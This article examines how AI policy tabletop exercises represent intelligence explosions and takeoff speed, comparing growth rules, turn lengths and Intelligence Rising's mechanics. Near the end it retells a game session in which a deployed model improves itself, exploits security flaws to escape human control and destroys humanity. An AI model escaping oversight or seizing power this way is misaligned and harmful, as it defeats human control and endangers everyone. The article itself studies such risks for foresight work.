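# Representing recursive self-improvement and sudden capability jumps in game mechanics

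## Intelligence explosions and how a game keeps time

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each improvement speeds up the next, so that AI progress accelerates sharply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the phrase to mean years of advances compressed into months or less. Researchers, officials and company staff rehearse such futures in tabletop exercises, which are facilitated role-plays where participants make decisions for governments, companies or other actors as a scenario unfolds.

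Each exercise needs rules for how fast AI improves, including the period when AI improves itself, and designers have handled this differently. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that began at Cambridge, research speeds up later research. The exercise that grew out of the forecast *AI 2027* takes its capabilities from a timeline, while RSI Simulator computes them from an economic model. RAND, an American policy research institute, has run games about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and some of these start only after the jump in capabilities.

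### From Good's machine to a feedback loop

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If someone built a machine that far outdid the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors, and he declined to predict how: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

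The explosion depends on the step repeating. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, and each should be better than the one before at AI research and other intellectual work. He follows recent usage in calling this process recursive self-improvement, a term he uses very broadly. It covers research in which humans still do almost everything, an AI that edits its own files, and an AI that builds a new system from scratch. It also covers loops that give a single speed-up or fizzle out.

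Two differences between the versions matter to anyone writing rules. Good's loop begins once a machine has passed human ability, whereas Ord's begins as soon as AI helps with AI research at all, so it can already be running weakly on the first turn of a game. Good's argument also contains no quantities, so a game designer has to decide how much better each machine is than its predecessor and how long it takes to build.

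By the autumn of 2026, the weak form of the loop had been documented. According to a summary of the 2026 paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the AI company Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. GovAI adds that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions because AI systems can run as many parallel copies. It describes the evidence that this would overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks as preliminary. Anthropic's figure is self-reported, and it measures how much of the work AI does rather than how much faster the research goes as a result. That speedup is called the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help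 than without it.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A slow takeoff leaves people time to adapt and respond, while the outcome of a fast one depends on the preparations they made beforehand. Many writers would now call a takeoff that lasts months fast, though it is only moderate on Bostrom's scale.

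Bostrom's scheme needs someone to judge when AI has reached human level, and people disagree about that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids the question. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while doubling in one year takes growth of 100%.

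Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked the record of world output for earlier breaks in this pattern, when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. He found two candidates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though perhaps not unprecedented.

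The word "slow" is misleading here, since an economy that doubles in four years is not slow by any ordinary standard. The online post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers hear "slow" and assume that advanced AI is further away.

A more serious limitation of Christiano's test is that it measures economic output, which can change at a different rate from AI capability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. World output may then shoot up without the four-year doubling first, even though technological progress is slow. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a similar gap in what she calls the classic fast-takeoff view. In that view, AI automates AI research, and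 a software feedback loop produces vastly superhuman systems within months, while physical technology barely changes. Physical technology then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days. Factories and national accounts would not show the explosion while it was happening. Tracking AI capability in a game is therefore not enough to determine whether its takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. The game also needs a rule for how the economy responds.

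Speed is also separate from smoothness. Progress accelerates when its rate keeps rising, whereas a discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. For example, an invented capability score that runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 accelerates but stays on its trend, while one that runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 40 breaks its trend at the last step. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the first kind to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that forecasts no discontinuity, even though AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

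Smooth acceleration is easy to confuse with a sudden break in the trend, because people see progress only at intervals. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement could mean larger jumps in capability from one model release to the next. The public would then see a sudden jump even if progress inside the laboratory was fast but continuous. Turns in a game have the same effect. Players who learn the state of AI once every two scenario years will see smooth acceleration as a series of widening jumps, and they cannot tell it from a real break in the trend unless the facilitator explains what happened in between.

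### A growth rule with three regimes

Much of the mathematical work on intelligence explosions starts from one short equation. With C for capability and t for time, it reads:

dC/dt = k · C^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows. On the right, k is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly current capability feeds back into further growth. (Ord writes A for C and r for p.) The effect of p is easiest to see in how long each doubling of capability takes.

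At p = 0, the term C^p equals 1, so capability has no effect on its own growth. It rises by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before because there is twice as much to add. At p = 1, growth is proportional to current capability, as with compound interest, so capability grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Values of p between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

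Above p = 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the idealised equation capability grows past every finite level before a fixed date. Ord illustrates this by retelling a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI supplies all the labour that keeps computing speeds doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Solomonoff's case corresponds to p = 2.

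Bostrom's formula helps explain what determines p. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the rate of change in intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or the effort going into the problem divided by how hard the system is to improve. Better AI raises the effort, but the easy improvements go first, which raises the difficulty. If the two rise in proportion, the fraction stays constant and p is 0. For p to exceed 1, the fraction has to grow faster than capability itself. The dispute over whether it would concerns elasticities and research bottlenecks, and it comes up again with RSI Simulator.

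Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow the equation to infinity. One reason is that capability may have a ceiling, which could come from the chips, the kind of algorithm, gaps in the training data, or some weakness in the AI that started the process. Exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve, and steeper growth can flatten in the same way. But the ceiling may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case the equation could describe an enormous range of capability before it fails.

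His other reason, which is less familiar and more directly relevant to games, is that every feedback loop takes time to complete. Ord calls this the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord shows that if the generation time has a minimum above zero, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, because only finitely many passes fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Solomonoff's model reaches infinity in finite time only because the time each doubling takes shrinks towards zero.

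Ord finds it plausible that progress would start as exponential growth at human speed and then pass through several phases. The growth rate would rise as automation shortens the loop, settle at a much higher level once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally fall as progress nears a ceiling. A game that models this shape needs a growth rate that changes during play, but progress never has to become infinite. A designer who wants only the danger of great speed can use a constant speed-up. In Ord's example, a tenfold speed-up fits a decade of human-only progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

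### The parts of a game that carry the growth

*Tabletop exercises*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a tabletop exercise, roughly, as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help. Exercises about AI keep this discussion and add game mechanics to represent technology that changes during play. In *Intelligence Rising*, as described by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, four to twelve players typically spend about four hours, including introductions and summaries, on a scenario that often spans ten to fourteen years.

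A game measures time in turns, each of which is one cycle of decisions and results and represents a stated span of scenario time. In Intelligence Rising, a turn represents two years, and a typical session has five to seven turns. Ord's point about feedback loops also applies to tabletop games, because they have a finite number of turns and each turn can add only a finite gain. A rule of the form "add this much per turn" therefore never produces an infinity, even where the matching continuous equation would.

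A research track is a numbered scale or set of levels on which the facilitator or the players record AI progress from turn to turn. Feedback enters when the position on the track affects the size of the next move. If a team advances one step per turn regardless of its position, and each step represents the same amount of capability, the game follows the equation with p = 0, even if its story describes machines that improve themselves. If each step represents a larger amount of capability than the last, the same rule produces accelerating growth.

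Dice and other random draws make the size or timing of an advance uncertain. They can produce a large jump by luck, but they create no feedback unless earlier progress changes the odds. A threshold is a value on the track that changes the rules or triggers an event when a player reaches it. A designer might set one at the level where AI can do most AI research, and double all research gains from there on. This is a crude way to make growth accelerate, but it is easy to run at a table.

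The facilitator can also introduce events that no player's action caused, called injects, such as a rival's unexpected breakthrough or the theft of a model. Progress can likewise be endogenous, meaning the game computes it from the players' choices, or scripted, meaning it follows a schedule set beforehand. The designer of a scripted game can make an explosion as steep as they like, but the players' research decisions do not affect when it happens.

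The facilitator runs the session and says what the players' actions led to. In the earliest form of Intelligence Rising, this was nearly the whole system. CSER recounts that players could attempt anything, publicly or in secret, and an expert facilitator answered with a narrative. A facilitator can produce any growth curve this way, smooth or with sudden jumps, without arithmetic. But two sessions with the same decisions may end differently, and the pace of AI depends on what the particular expert finds believable. The team later codified the resources, the research options, how actions are resolved and how random events are generated, which made sessions more consistent and lowered the expertise a facilitator needed.

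A game's end condition can be a number of turns, a victory, a catastrophe or a level of technology. Early sessions of Intelligence Rising typically went on until radically transformative AI emerged, meaning AI that could change most of life and society in practically irreversible ways.

### Time to decide

An intelligence explosion is hard to fit into a game with two-year turns. Four hours divided among five to seven turns leaves at most 35 to 50 minutes for each, in which the players have to work out what changed over two years, negotiate and choose. If AI followed Solomonoff's toy model, used here only as an illustration, the first turn would contain one doubling of computer speed and the second would contain all the others. The players would get one round of decisions between a world they recognise and the end of the scenario, knowing only that computers had become twice as fast.

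Shorter turns are of limited help, because a ten-year scenario in one-week turns has about 520 of them and would take some 43 hours at five minutes each. The designer can instead start with two-year turns and shorten them to a month or a week when the explosion begins. That gives the players something to do during the critical period, but it also gives them time to deliberate that the people they represent would lack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the world to have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. The fast takeoff in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* leaves even less chance to respond, since nobody need notice anything unusual "before the game is already lost". An exercise that reproduced this faithfully would put the important decisions in the early turns, when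 nothing seems urgent, and the players might not learn which decisions those were until after the game had ended.

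## Do equal gains each turn assume a slow takeoff?

The simplest growth rule for a tabletop exercise moves a team up its research track by the same number every turn. A critic might object that such a game has ruled out an intelligence explosion before anyone sits down. The objection holds if four things are true of the game:

1. The rules add a fixed number to the track each turn.
2. That number measures capability on a linear scale, so that going from 5 to 6 is as large an improvement as going from 1 to 2.
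3. Every turn covers the same span of scenario time.
4. No other rule makes the gain larger as the level rises.

This list is a reconstruction, not any one critic's wording. Together, the premises mean that capability rises by equal amounts over equal periods, which is the p = 0 case of the growth equation and excludes acceleration.

Equal gains each turn rule out acceleration, but they don't necessarily make a takeoff slow. Its length depends on how many steps the designer puts between human-level and vastly superhuman AI, and on how long each step takes. Suppose human-level AI is at 4 on the track and vastly superhuman AI is at 7, with two-year turns and one step per turn. The takeoff lasts six years, which Bostrom would call moderate. His slow takeoff takes decades, so it would need at least ten such turns, more than a typical session of Intelligence Rising has. If vastly superhuman AI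 is at 5 instead, the takeoff takes one turn.

### Three growth rules over five turns

A game about recursive self-improvement has most reason to drop the premise that gains do not depend on the level reached. The table compares three rules using invented numbers, with capability C starting at 1 and a constant k of 0.5. The first rule adds k each turn, the second adds k times C, and the third adds k times C squared.

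| Turn | Constant gain | Gain proportional to C | Gain proportional to C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.1 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 324 |

The three games are identical after one turn, and after two they are still close enough for a few dice rolls to hide the difference. By the fifth turn, capability under the squared rule is more than 90 times that under the constant rule. It would reach about 53,000 on the sixth turn and about 1.4 billion on the seventh. Ord shows that squared growth in equal steps is doubly exponential, so the number of digits roughly doubles every turn.

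For the first half of the session, players who could see the track but not the rule would have little evidence of which rule was in use. Researchers watching real AI progress have a similar problem. Ord points out that nobody can tell from the returns over a limited period whether a process will explode, because faster growth in one period can make up for slow growth in another. A facilitator could reproduce that uncertainty by secretly choosing one of the three rules before play, though this suggestion comes from the arithmetic rather than a published mechanic.

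### How a turn can hide an explosion

The squared rule looks explosive in the table, but the turns are actually holding it back. In its continuous version, with time t counted in turns, the rule is:

dC/dt = 0.5 · C²

Starting from C = 1, the solution is:

C = 1 / (1 − t/2)

In continuous time, capability is 2 at time 1, 4 at time 1.5 and 20 at time 1.9, and it grows without limit as time approaches 2. In the turn-based game, capability is only 2.6 at time 2, and the players have three turns left.

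The gap comes from compounding. In the turn-based game, the AI that exists at the start of a turn does all of that turn's research, and its discoveries don't help until the next turn. Ord compares this to interest, which grows faster when the bank compounds it daily rather than yearly, and notes that the difference matters much more when growth is faster than exponential. Shorter turns narrow the gap slowly. If the designer halves the length of each turn and halves k to match, capability at time 2 is about 3.7. With quarter-length turns, it is about 5.4.

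Neither version is right in general, because the correct figures depend on the generation time. If one pass round the feedback loop takes a whole turn, the turn-based figures are correct and the continuous curve describes research that nobody could do. If a turn lasts two years and a pass takes six months, four passes fit into each turn. The players should then be in the fourth row of the table after their first round of decisions, with a capability of 5.1 under the proportional rule or 24.5 under the squared one. A designer who chooses two-year turns because they make for a good session, and applies the growth rule once per turn, has also chosen a generation time of two years, probably without meaning to.

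Wargamers have noticed side effects of this kind. According to The Forge, an Australian defence site, the turn cycle in many wargames "inadvertently dictates force posture". Players can often attack only in their own turn, so both sides switch between attack and defence as turns alternate, whatever their commanders would prefer.

One fix is to have the facilitator calculate the growth that happens within each turn. For the squared rule with k = 0.5, the exact result of one turn is C / (1 − 0.5C). Starting from 1, this gives 2 after the first turn. The second turn would require dividing by zero, which means that capability becomes infinite by the end of that turn. A rulebook could therefore set a threshold of 2 and move any team that starts a turn at or above it straight to the designer's ceiling.

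### What one step on the track is worth

To object to equal gains, a critic also needs to know what the numbers on the track measure, and AI capability has no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo scores have risen roughly in a straight line over the years. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord finds it unclear which description is better, and he thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

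A research track could therefore go up by one each turn while capability doubles. If turns are of equal length, this is only the steady exponential growth of the p = 1 case. To represent an explosion without changing the track's pace or the length of turns, the designer would have to make each new level multiply capability by more than the last, first doubling it, then quadrupling it, and so on.

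Many tracks have no scale of either kind. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version of the Cambridge game with a technology tree, in which progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones. The tree puts technologies in order but doesn't show how large an advance each one is. A player who unlocks one per turn might be making steady progress or accelerating, depending on what the technologies can do, so the critic's premise about a linear scale is undefined for such a game.

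A designer can avoid this by tying each level to something measurable. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, did so in a two-hour exercise in which three of its researchers played themselves, with their current priorities. They pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning roughly that it could complete tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR expected such systems in 12 to 18 months. The AI stayed at this level throughout, so the exercise needed no growth rule, but it was partly meant to estimate how much faster the researchers would work. A game in which AI speeds up its own development needs that kind of estimate for every level on its track.

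However, time horizons have a drawback as a scale for the upper levels. Ord likens them to the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system is perfectly reliable at the tested tasks. Such a system could still lack abilities that the test leaves out, such as continual learning or creativity. A track built on time horizons could therefore show an infinite jump when the AI had only stopped making mistakes in a fairly narrow range of computer work.

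### Turns that get shorter

Most wargames satisfy the premise about time, since they typically divide it into even units, as LECMgt's *Wargaming Hybrid Warfare Part II* notes. *Time, Space, and the Hex*, a chapter on wargame design, describes an exception, *Sedan 1940*, whose daytime turns last two hours and night turns four. Russell's *Time Distortion in Wargames* describes another, the *Shields & Swords II* games, whose turns stand for no defined period. Russell expects some players to think this fails the designer's duty to be accurate.

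Wargame Developments (2019), a group of wargame designers, calls the general technique of varying how much time a turn covers "variable-length bounds" in its handbook. If the two armies obviously won't meet for 12 hours, the umpire moves the clock on by 12 hours instead of running 12 one-hour turns. In a game about AI, equal gains each turn can represent an intelligence explosion if each turn covers much less time than the one before.

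Suppose each level doubles capability and every team rises exactly one level per turn. The first turn covers 12 months, and each later turn covers half as much time as the one before. Players see only a marker that moves up one space per turn, but capability is 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18, 8 after 21 and 32 after 23.25. The fifth turn lasts about three weeks, and all the remaining doublings, however many there are, fit into the three weeks or so before month 24. With t in years, these points lie exactly on the curve C = 1 / (1 − t/2), the same explosion that year-long turns reduced to 2.6 under the squared rule.

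This is Solomonoff's toy model with a first doubling of one year instead of two. Ord proves a more general result about feedback loops in which each pass takes time. Capability exceeds every finite level before a fixed date if, and only if, the durations of the passes add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Adding 1 to capability on every pass is therefore enough if the passes shorten quickly enough. Ord is writing about AI research rather than games, but if each turn stands for one pass, a linear track with a fixed gain per turn and no bonus for better AI can still represent an explosion.

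An unlimited number of turns can fit before a fixed date only if the turns shorten fast enough. Turns of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, where the nth turn is 12 months divided by n, do not, because their total eventually exceeds any limit. This hardly matters in a game, because five of those turns take 27.4 months, against 23.25 for turns that halve each time, and the extra four months would not change what participants learn about the future.

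Shrinking turns also upset the other rules, which is a harder problem. *Time, Space, and the Hex* recommends checking movement against turn length, so that no unit can move further in a turn than it really could in that time. By the same test, a three-week turn should not be long enough for a government to negotiate a treaty, pass it and set up an inspectorate, or for a company to build a data centre. Actions that players completed in the first turn would later have to take several turns, or stop being useful. This is extra work for the designer, but it also shows players what fast AI progress would do to slow institutions.

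Wargame Developments warns that its technique is difficult to grasp because different units reach their critical events at different times. An AI exercise has the same problem when one laboratory's research is exploding and another's isn't, or when a company can act in days but a legislature needs months. The handbook advises keeping a standard slice of time and allowing several slices in one turn. With one-month slices, for example, a facilitator could cover twelve per turn in quiet years and one per turn during an explosion. The exercise based on *AI 2027* already uses rounds of a few months.

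### A one-year takeoff inside a three-year round

Long turns can also cause the opposite mistake, making a gradual takeoff look like a discontinuity. The *AGI development role-playing game*, a set of rules that a player of Intelligence Rising wrote up for others to use, for example, has five rounds of three years each. Its 8 to 20 players represent the American and Chinese governments, Tencent, Alphabet, and the AI alignment community.

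The objection about equal gains does not apply to this game because its rules include no numerical research track. The game makers decide how fast AI improves. They begin each round with five to eight scenarios written in response to the players' earlier actions. The groups then have 20 minutes to make arrangements with one another, and each may submit one private action during that time. They have 10 more minutes to present up to two public actions per group. The game makers may then take 5 to 10 minutes to prepare the next scenarios.

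But they can show it only at three-year intervals. Suppose that AI passes from human level to far beyond it over 12 months, improving a little every week, and that the takeoff is equally likely to begin at any point in a round. Two times out of three, it will end within the same round, and the players will go from AI that is at most human-level to vastly superhuman AI without making a decision in between. Otherwise, they get one chance to act partway through. The scenarios can describe the intermediate months in detail, but the players learn about them too late to change what happened.

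Rounding has a similar effect on races between rivals. If two companies reach the same level of AI six months apart, there is a five in six chance that both dates fall in the same three-year round, and the game shows a tie. Otherwise, the follower appears to be a whole round, or three years, behind. With two-year rounds, the chance of a tie is three in four.

The lost lead may be one of the most important facts in the scenario. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. If the follower traces the curve from the shrinking-turn example six months late, the leader is twice as capable at month 18 and seven times as capable at month 23. If the game shows the two companies drawing level, players cannot negotiate over that gap, steal the leader's model or slow the leader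 down.

According to Avin and colleagues, the 2019 version of the Cambridge game had turns of one or two years, so it was prone to the same errors, but less so. A game maker can reduce these errors without shortening the rounds by writing dates into the scenarios ("Alphabet had this in March, Tencent in September") and ruling on which actions came too late. This preserves the lead in the story, but players still can't make decisions during the takeoff.

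### Why designers keep the increments steady

Steady increments make a game simpler to play. StrategyPage's *Military Wargaming Update* calls "Keep it Simple" the most important rule of game design and warns that designers are always tempted to add one more thing. When a track goes up by one each turn, everyone at the table can see where each team stands and where it will probably be next turn, so they can spend their time on policy and negotiation instead of arithmetic.

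Steady progress also limits how much the players must absorb at once. In the eight-player version of the Cambridge game, Avin and colleagues found that new AI capabilities multiplied the options so quickly that they could overwhelm people. Accelerating growth would make this worse. Under the squared rule, the fifth turn adds almost 13 times as much capability as the first four turns together. If new options arrived in the same proportion, the players would meet nearly all of them in the last half hour.

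A more fundamental defence is that nobody knows the correct growth rule. The Wargame Developments handbook says that a rule writer always reaches a point where research runs out and guessing begins, and that a highly detailed results table is illogical after that point. Feedback makes a bad guess matter much more. If k is 0.4 instead of 0.5, capability after five turns falls from 3.5 to 3 under the constant rule and from 7.6 to 5.4 under the proportional rule. Under the squared rule it falls from 324 to 57, so how the session ends depends on one uncertain number. Ord makes a related point about real AI, that small differences near the border between kinds of growth lead to very different futures, while the available measurements are rough and noisy.

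This is a good reason to distrust any precise formula, but the constant rule is not neutral either. Choosing a constant gain means guessing that there is no feedback, which is hard to defend in a game about AI doing AI research. The constant rule also errs in a consistent direction. It lets participants believe that the next turn will be much like this one, though people run these exercises largely because it might not be.

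Avin and colleagues come close to this objection when they argue for role-play. They argue that a single expert finds it too difficult to think beyond linear views of reality, whereas a role-play lets a group explore non-linear effects. Players can create those effects through an arms race or a broken agreement, even when the technology advances evenly. But a linear research track removes one of the main sources of non-linear effects.

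A game can drop the linear assumption and keep much of its simplicity. The players' marker can still move one space per turn while the facilitator keeps a sheet that lists, for each space, what the AI can do and how long the next turn lasts. A designer can fill in the sheet by working backwards, which Wargame Developments calls top-down design. The designer starts with the overall result, asks what mainly caused it, and puts only those causes into the rules. The handbook describes this as the only practical way to fit a game into a set amount of time. For example, if an exercise has to fit three decisions into a one-year takeoff, the turns in that year can last no more than four months, however long the earlier turns were.

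## Intelligence Rising: research that speeds research until the last level

Every turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years, so the game represents acceleration by letting teams do more per turn. Some of the research a team completes adds to its research capacity, starting on the next turn. This continues until someone reaches the top of the technology tree. The game then ends with a dice roll for safety and a story about what happened next.

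### From free role-play to a rulebook

At first the game had no growth rule. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces the game to a July 2017 exercise by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Shahar Avin of CSER. The exercise had three players and, as CSER puts it, "did not end well". Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea over the next two years. Players chose their own roles in government, business, campaign groups or international bodies.

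Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. The players could therefore produce surprises, but no rule set the pace of AI. The facilitator decided it, sometimes using a random number generator. One session, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, China preparing a small city on Mars, and newspaper reports that AGI existed. Sources in the story gave estimates from 25% to 75% for the chance that it was safe.

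Free play also made it hard to find patterns across sessions, because each had different roles and a different world. At a five-day workshop at FHI in late summer 2019, the designers wrote the first structured version, with four teams, a technology tree and dice. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The designers then moved the game online because of the pandemic, simplified the tree and added formal conditions for winning and losing. They also added "concerns", harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. In-person sessions resumed in 2022. The core rules of the online version hardly changed up to July 2024.

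### One turn

A session has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each, according to Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for new players. Each team plays a government (the United States or China) or a technology company (Alphabet or Tencent, in the slides). The teams spend most of each round negotiating and deciding what to do.

Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public. The many options include proposing a treaty, hacking a rival, mobilising troops and starting a recruitment drive. These actions draw on four resources: hard power, soft power, cyber power and a budget. The team must also assign all its AI talent to research projects, either openly or in secret. Talent is a single number for research capacity, which in this version covers researchers, data and computing power. Teams commit to their choices without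 knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves everything at once.

For each uncertain result, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and counts every 5 or 6 as a success. In the 2019 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent the team put into it. Projects with more talent therefore progressed faster on average, though any single roll could produce few successes.

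The facilitator still has a lot of discretion, because players can propose policy actions that no rule covers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed, for example, in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and decided whether an advanced AI system was safe.

### Two lanes and four levels

The online version replaces the branching technology tree of 2019 with two lanes. One covers AI that handles language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels.

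The slides show three cards from the first level of the language lane. "General Language Model" is a paper, meaning basic research, and gives the team one extra talent. "Prompt Continuation" is a product and adds one to the budget. "Automated Propaganda" is a capability and adds one to soft power. Teams have to develop the basic technology before they can build the products and capabilities that depend on it.

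At the fourth level, basic research leads to two possible systems. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of a wide range of specialised AI systems that together can do what a general intelligence could, without being a single agent. The designers count both as radically transformative AI and compare the change they would bring to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

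The steps between levels are therefore very unequal. A team that climbs one level per turn goes from software that continues text to a transformation of human society in four turns, or eight years. Even without feedback, a steady climb up this tree would represent accelerating change.

### Papers that add researchers

The extra talent on the "General Language Model" card is the simplest form of the feedback loop. A team spends talent on a paper, gains more talent from it, and can spend that on further papers. Products and capabilities also feed back, but less directly. A team can use the budget from a product to hire researchers, or the soft power from a capability to attract them, but either move uses one of its two policy actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that company teams prioritized projects that would increase their research capacity.

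The one-in-three success rate comes from the slides, but the slides do not include the cost of a paper. For illustration, suppose that a paper takes two successes and always adds one talent, and that a company starts with six talent and spends all of it on papers. Six dice produce two successes on average, so the company completes one paper in its first turn and begins the second with seven talent. From then on, each unit of talent produces an average of one-sixth of a new unit per turn:

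talent after n turns = 6 · (7/6)^n

Capacity doubles in about 4.5 turns, or nine years at two years a turn. After five turns, the company has about 13 talent and seven completed papers. Without the bonus, it would still have six talent and would have five completed papers.

This is the p = 1 case of the growth equation, with research capacity growing by about 8% a year. Larger rewards would make growth faster, but it would still be exponential. If each paper added two talent, capacity would double in 2.4 turns, or just under five years. Doubling times would shorten only if higher-level papers gave more talent per success than lower-level ones. The tree also caps this growth, because a team that has completed every paper with a talent bonus can get no more talent this way.

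It's also unclear who the extra researchers are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the talent rule originally represented a pattern they saw in 2019 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where breakthroughs made other talented people want to work there. Research feeds further research in this pattern, but humans do all of it, whereas recursive self-improvement requires AI to do some of the work. Avin and colleagues mention this only as a possibility, suggesting that players' trouble with the growing number of options could reflect a real problem "if AI progress lends itself to faster AI R&D".

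A single talent number can represent both human experts and AI researchers, which keeps the game simple, but the two grow differently. Human experts are scarce, and a company often recruits them from a rival, whereas it can run as many copies of an AI researcher as the available computers allow. Players who see their talent rise from six to 13 can't tell how much of the increase comes from AI, so they have no progress multiplier to watch or try to limit.

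### What the loop does to policy and safety

Research capacity grows during the game, but policy capacity stays fixed. A government has two actions each turn, a limit meant to make attention scarce. In the illustration, the company starts with three dice for each policy action a government can take, and after five turns it has more than six per action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. In a typical game, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed side effects of AI and hostile moves between the United States and China.

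The loop also gives companies a reason to leave safety research until late. Suppose the company in the illustration devotes one of its first five turns entirely to safety. Whichever turn it picks, it has four left for papers and ends with about 11 talent. Doing the safety work first gives it six dice and an average of two successes, while waiting until the fifth turn gives it 11 dice and an average of nearly four. Waiting therefore almost doubles the safety research without reducing the company's capability, provided no rival reaches the last level in the meantime.

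Company teams behaved much like this in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. They put most of their capacity into basic research, then hurried to develop the missing safety technologies as they approached the last level, while urging others to contribute too. The facilitators attribute this to racing between companies. But under the game's arithmetic, a company with no rivals would have the same reason to wait, so the talent rule may explain some of the behaviour. Real laboratories may have a similar incentive if their research capacity is growing quickly. But waiting is riskier for them than in the game, since some safety problems may take years to solve however many researchers work on them.

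### The last level ends the game

A team wins by safely developing AGI or CAIS, or by getting one of its four resources three points above the next-highest team's and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops a transformative system without sufficient safety measures. Teams occasionally win through superior cyber power before the last level.

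When a team deploys a system from the fourth level, the facilitator makes a safety check, usually with dice, and narrates the ending. Teams that reach the last level together roll separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending.

TIME's 2025 article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Research successes had brought human-level systems within reach by 2027, and no team had spent anything on safety that turn. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model then recursively improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and wiped out humanity with new nanotechnology.

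The players chose to deploy the model, but everything after that was narrated. Intelligence Rising has a weak feedback loop during play and a much stronger one only in the narration. The designers therefore don't need a rule for how quickly a human-level AI improves itself, or a way for players to make decisions while it does. They can devote all four hours to the years before, when the players' choices still make a difference.

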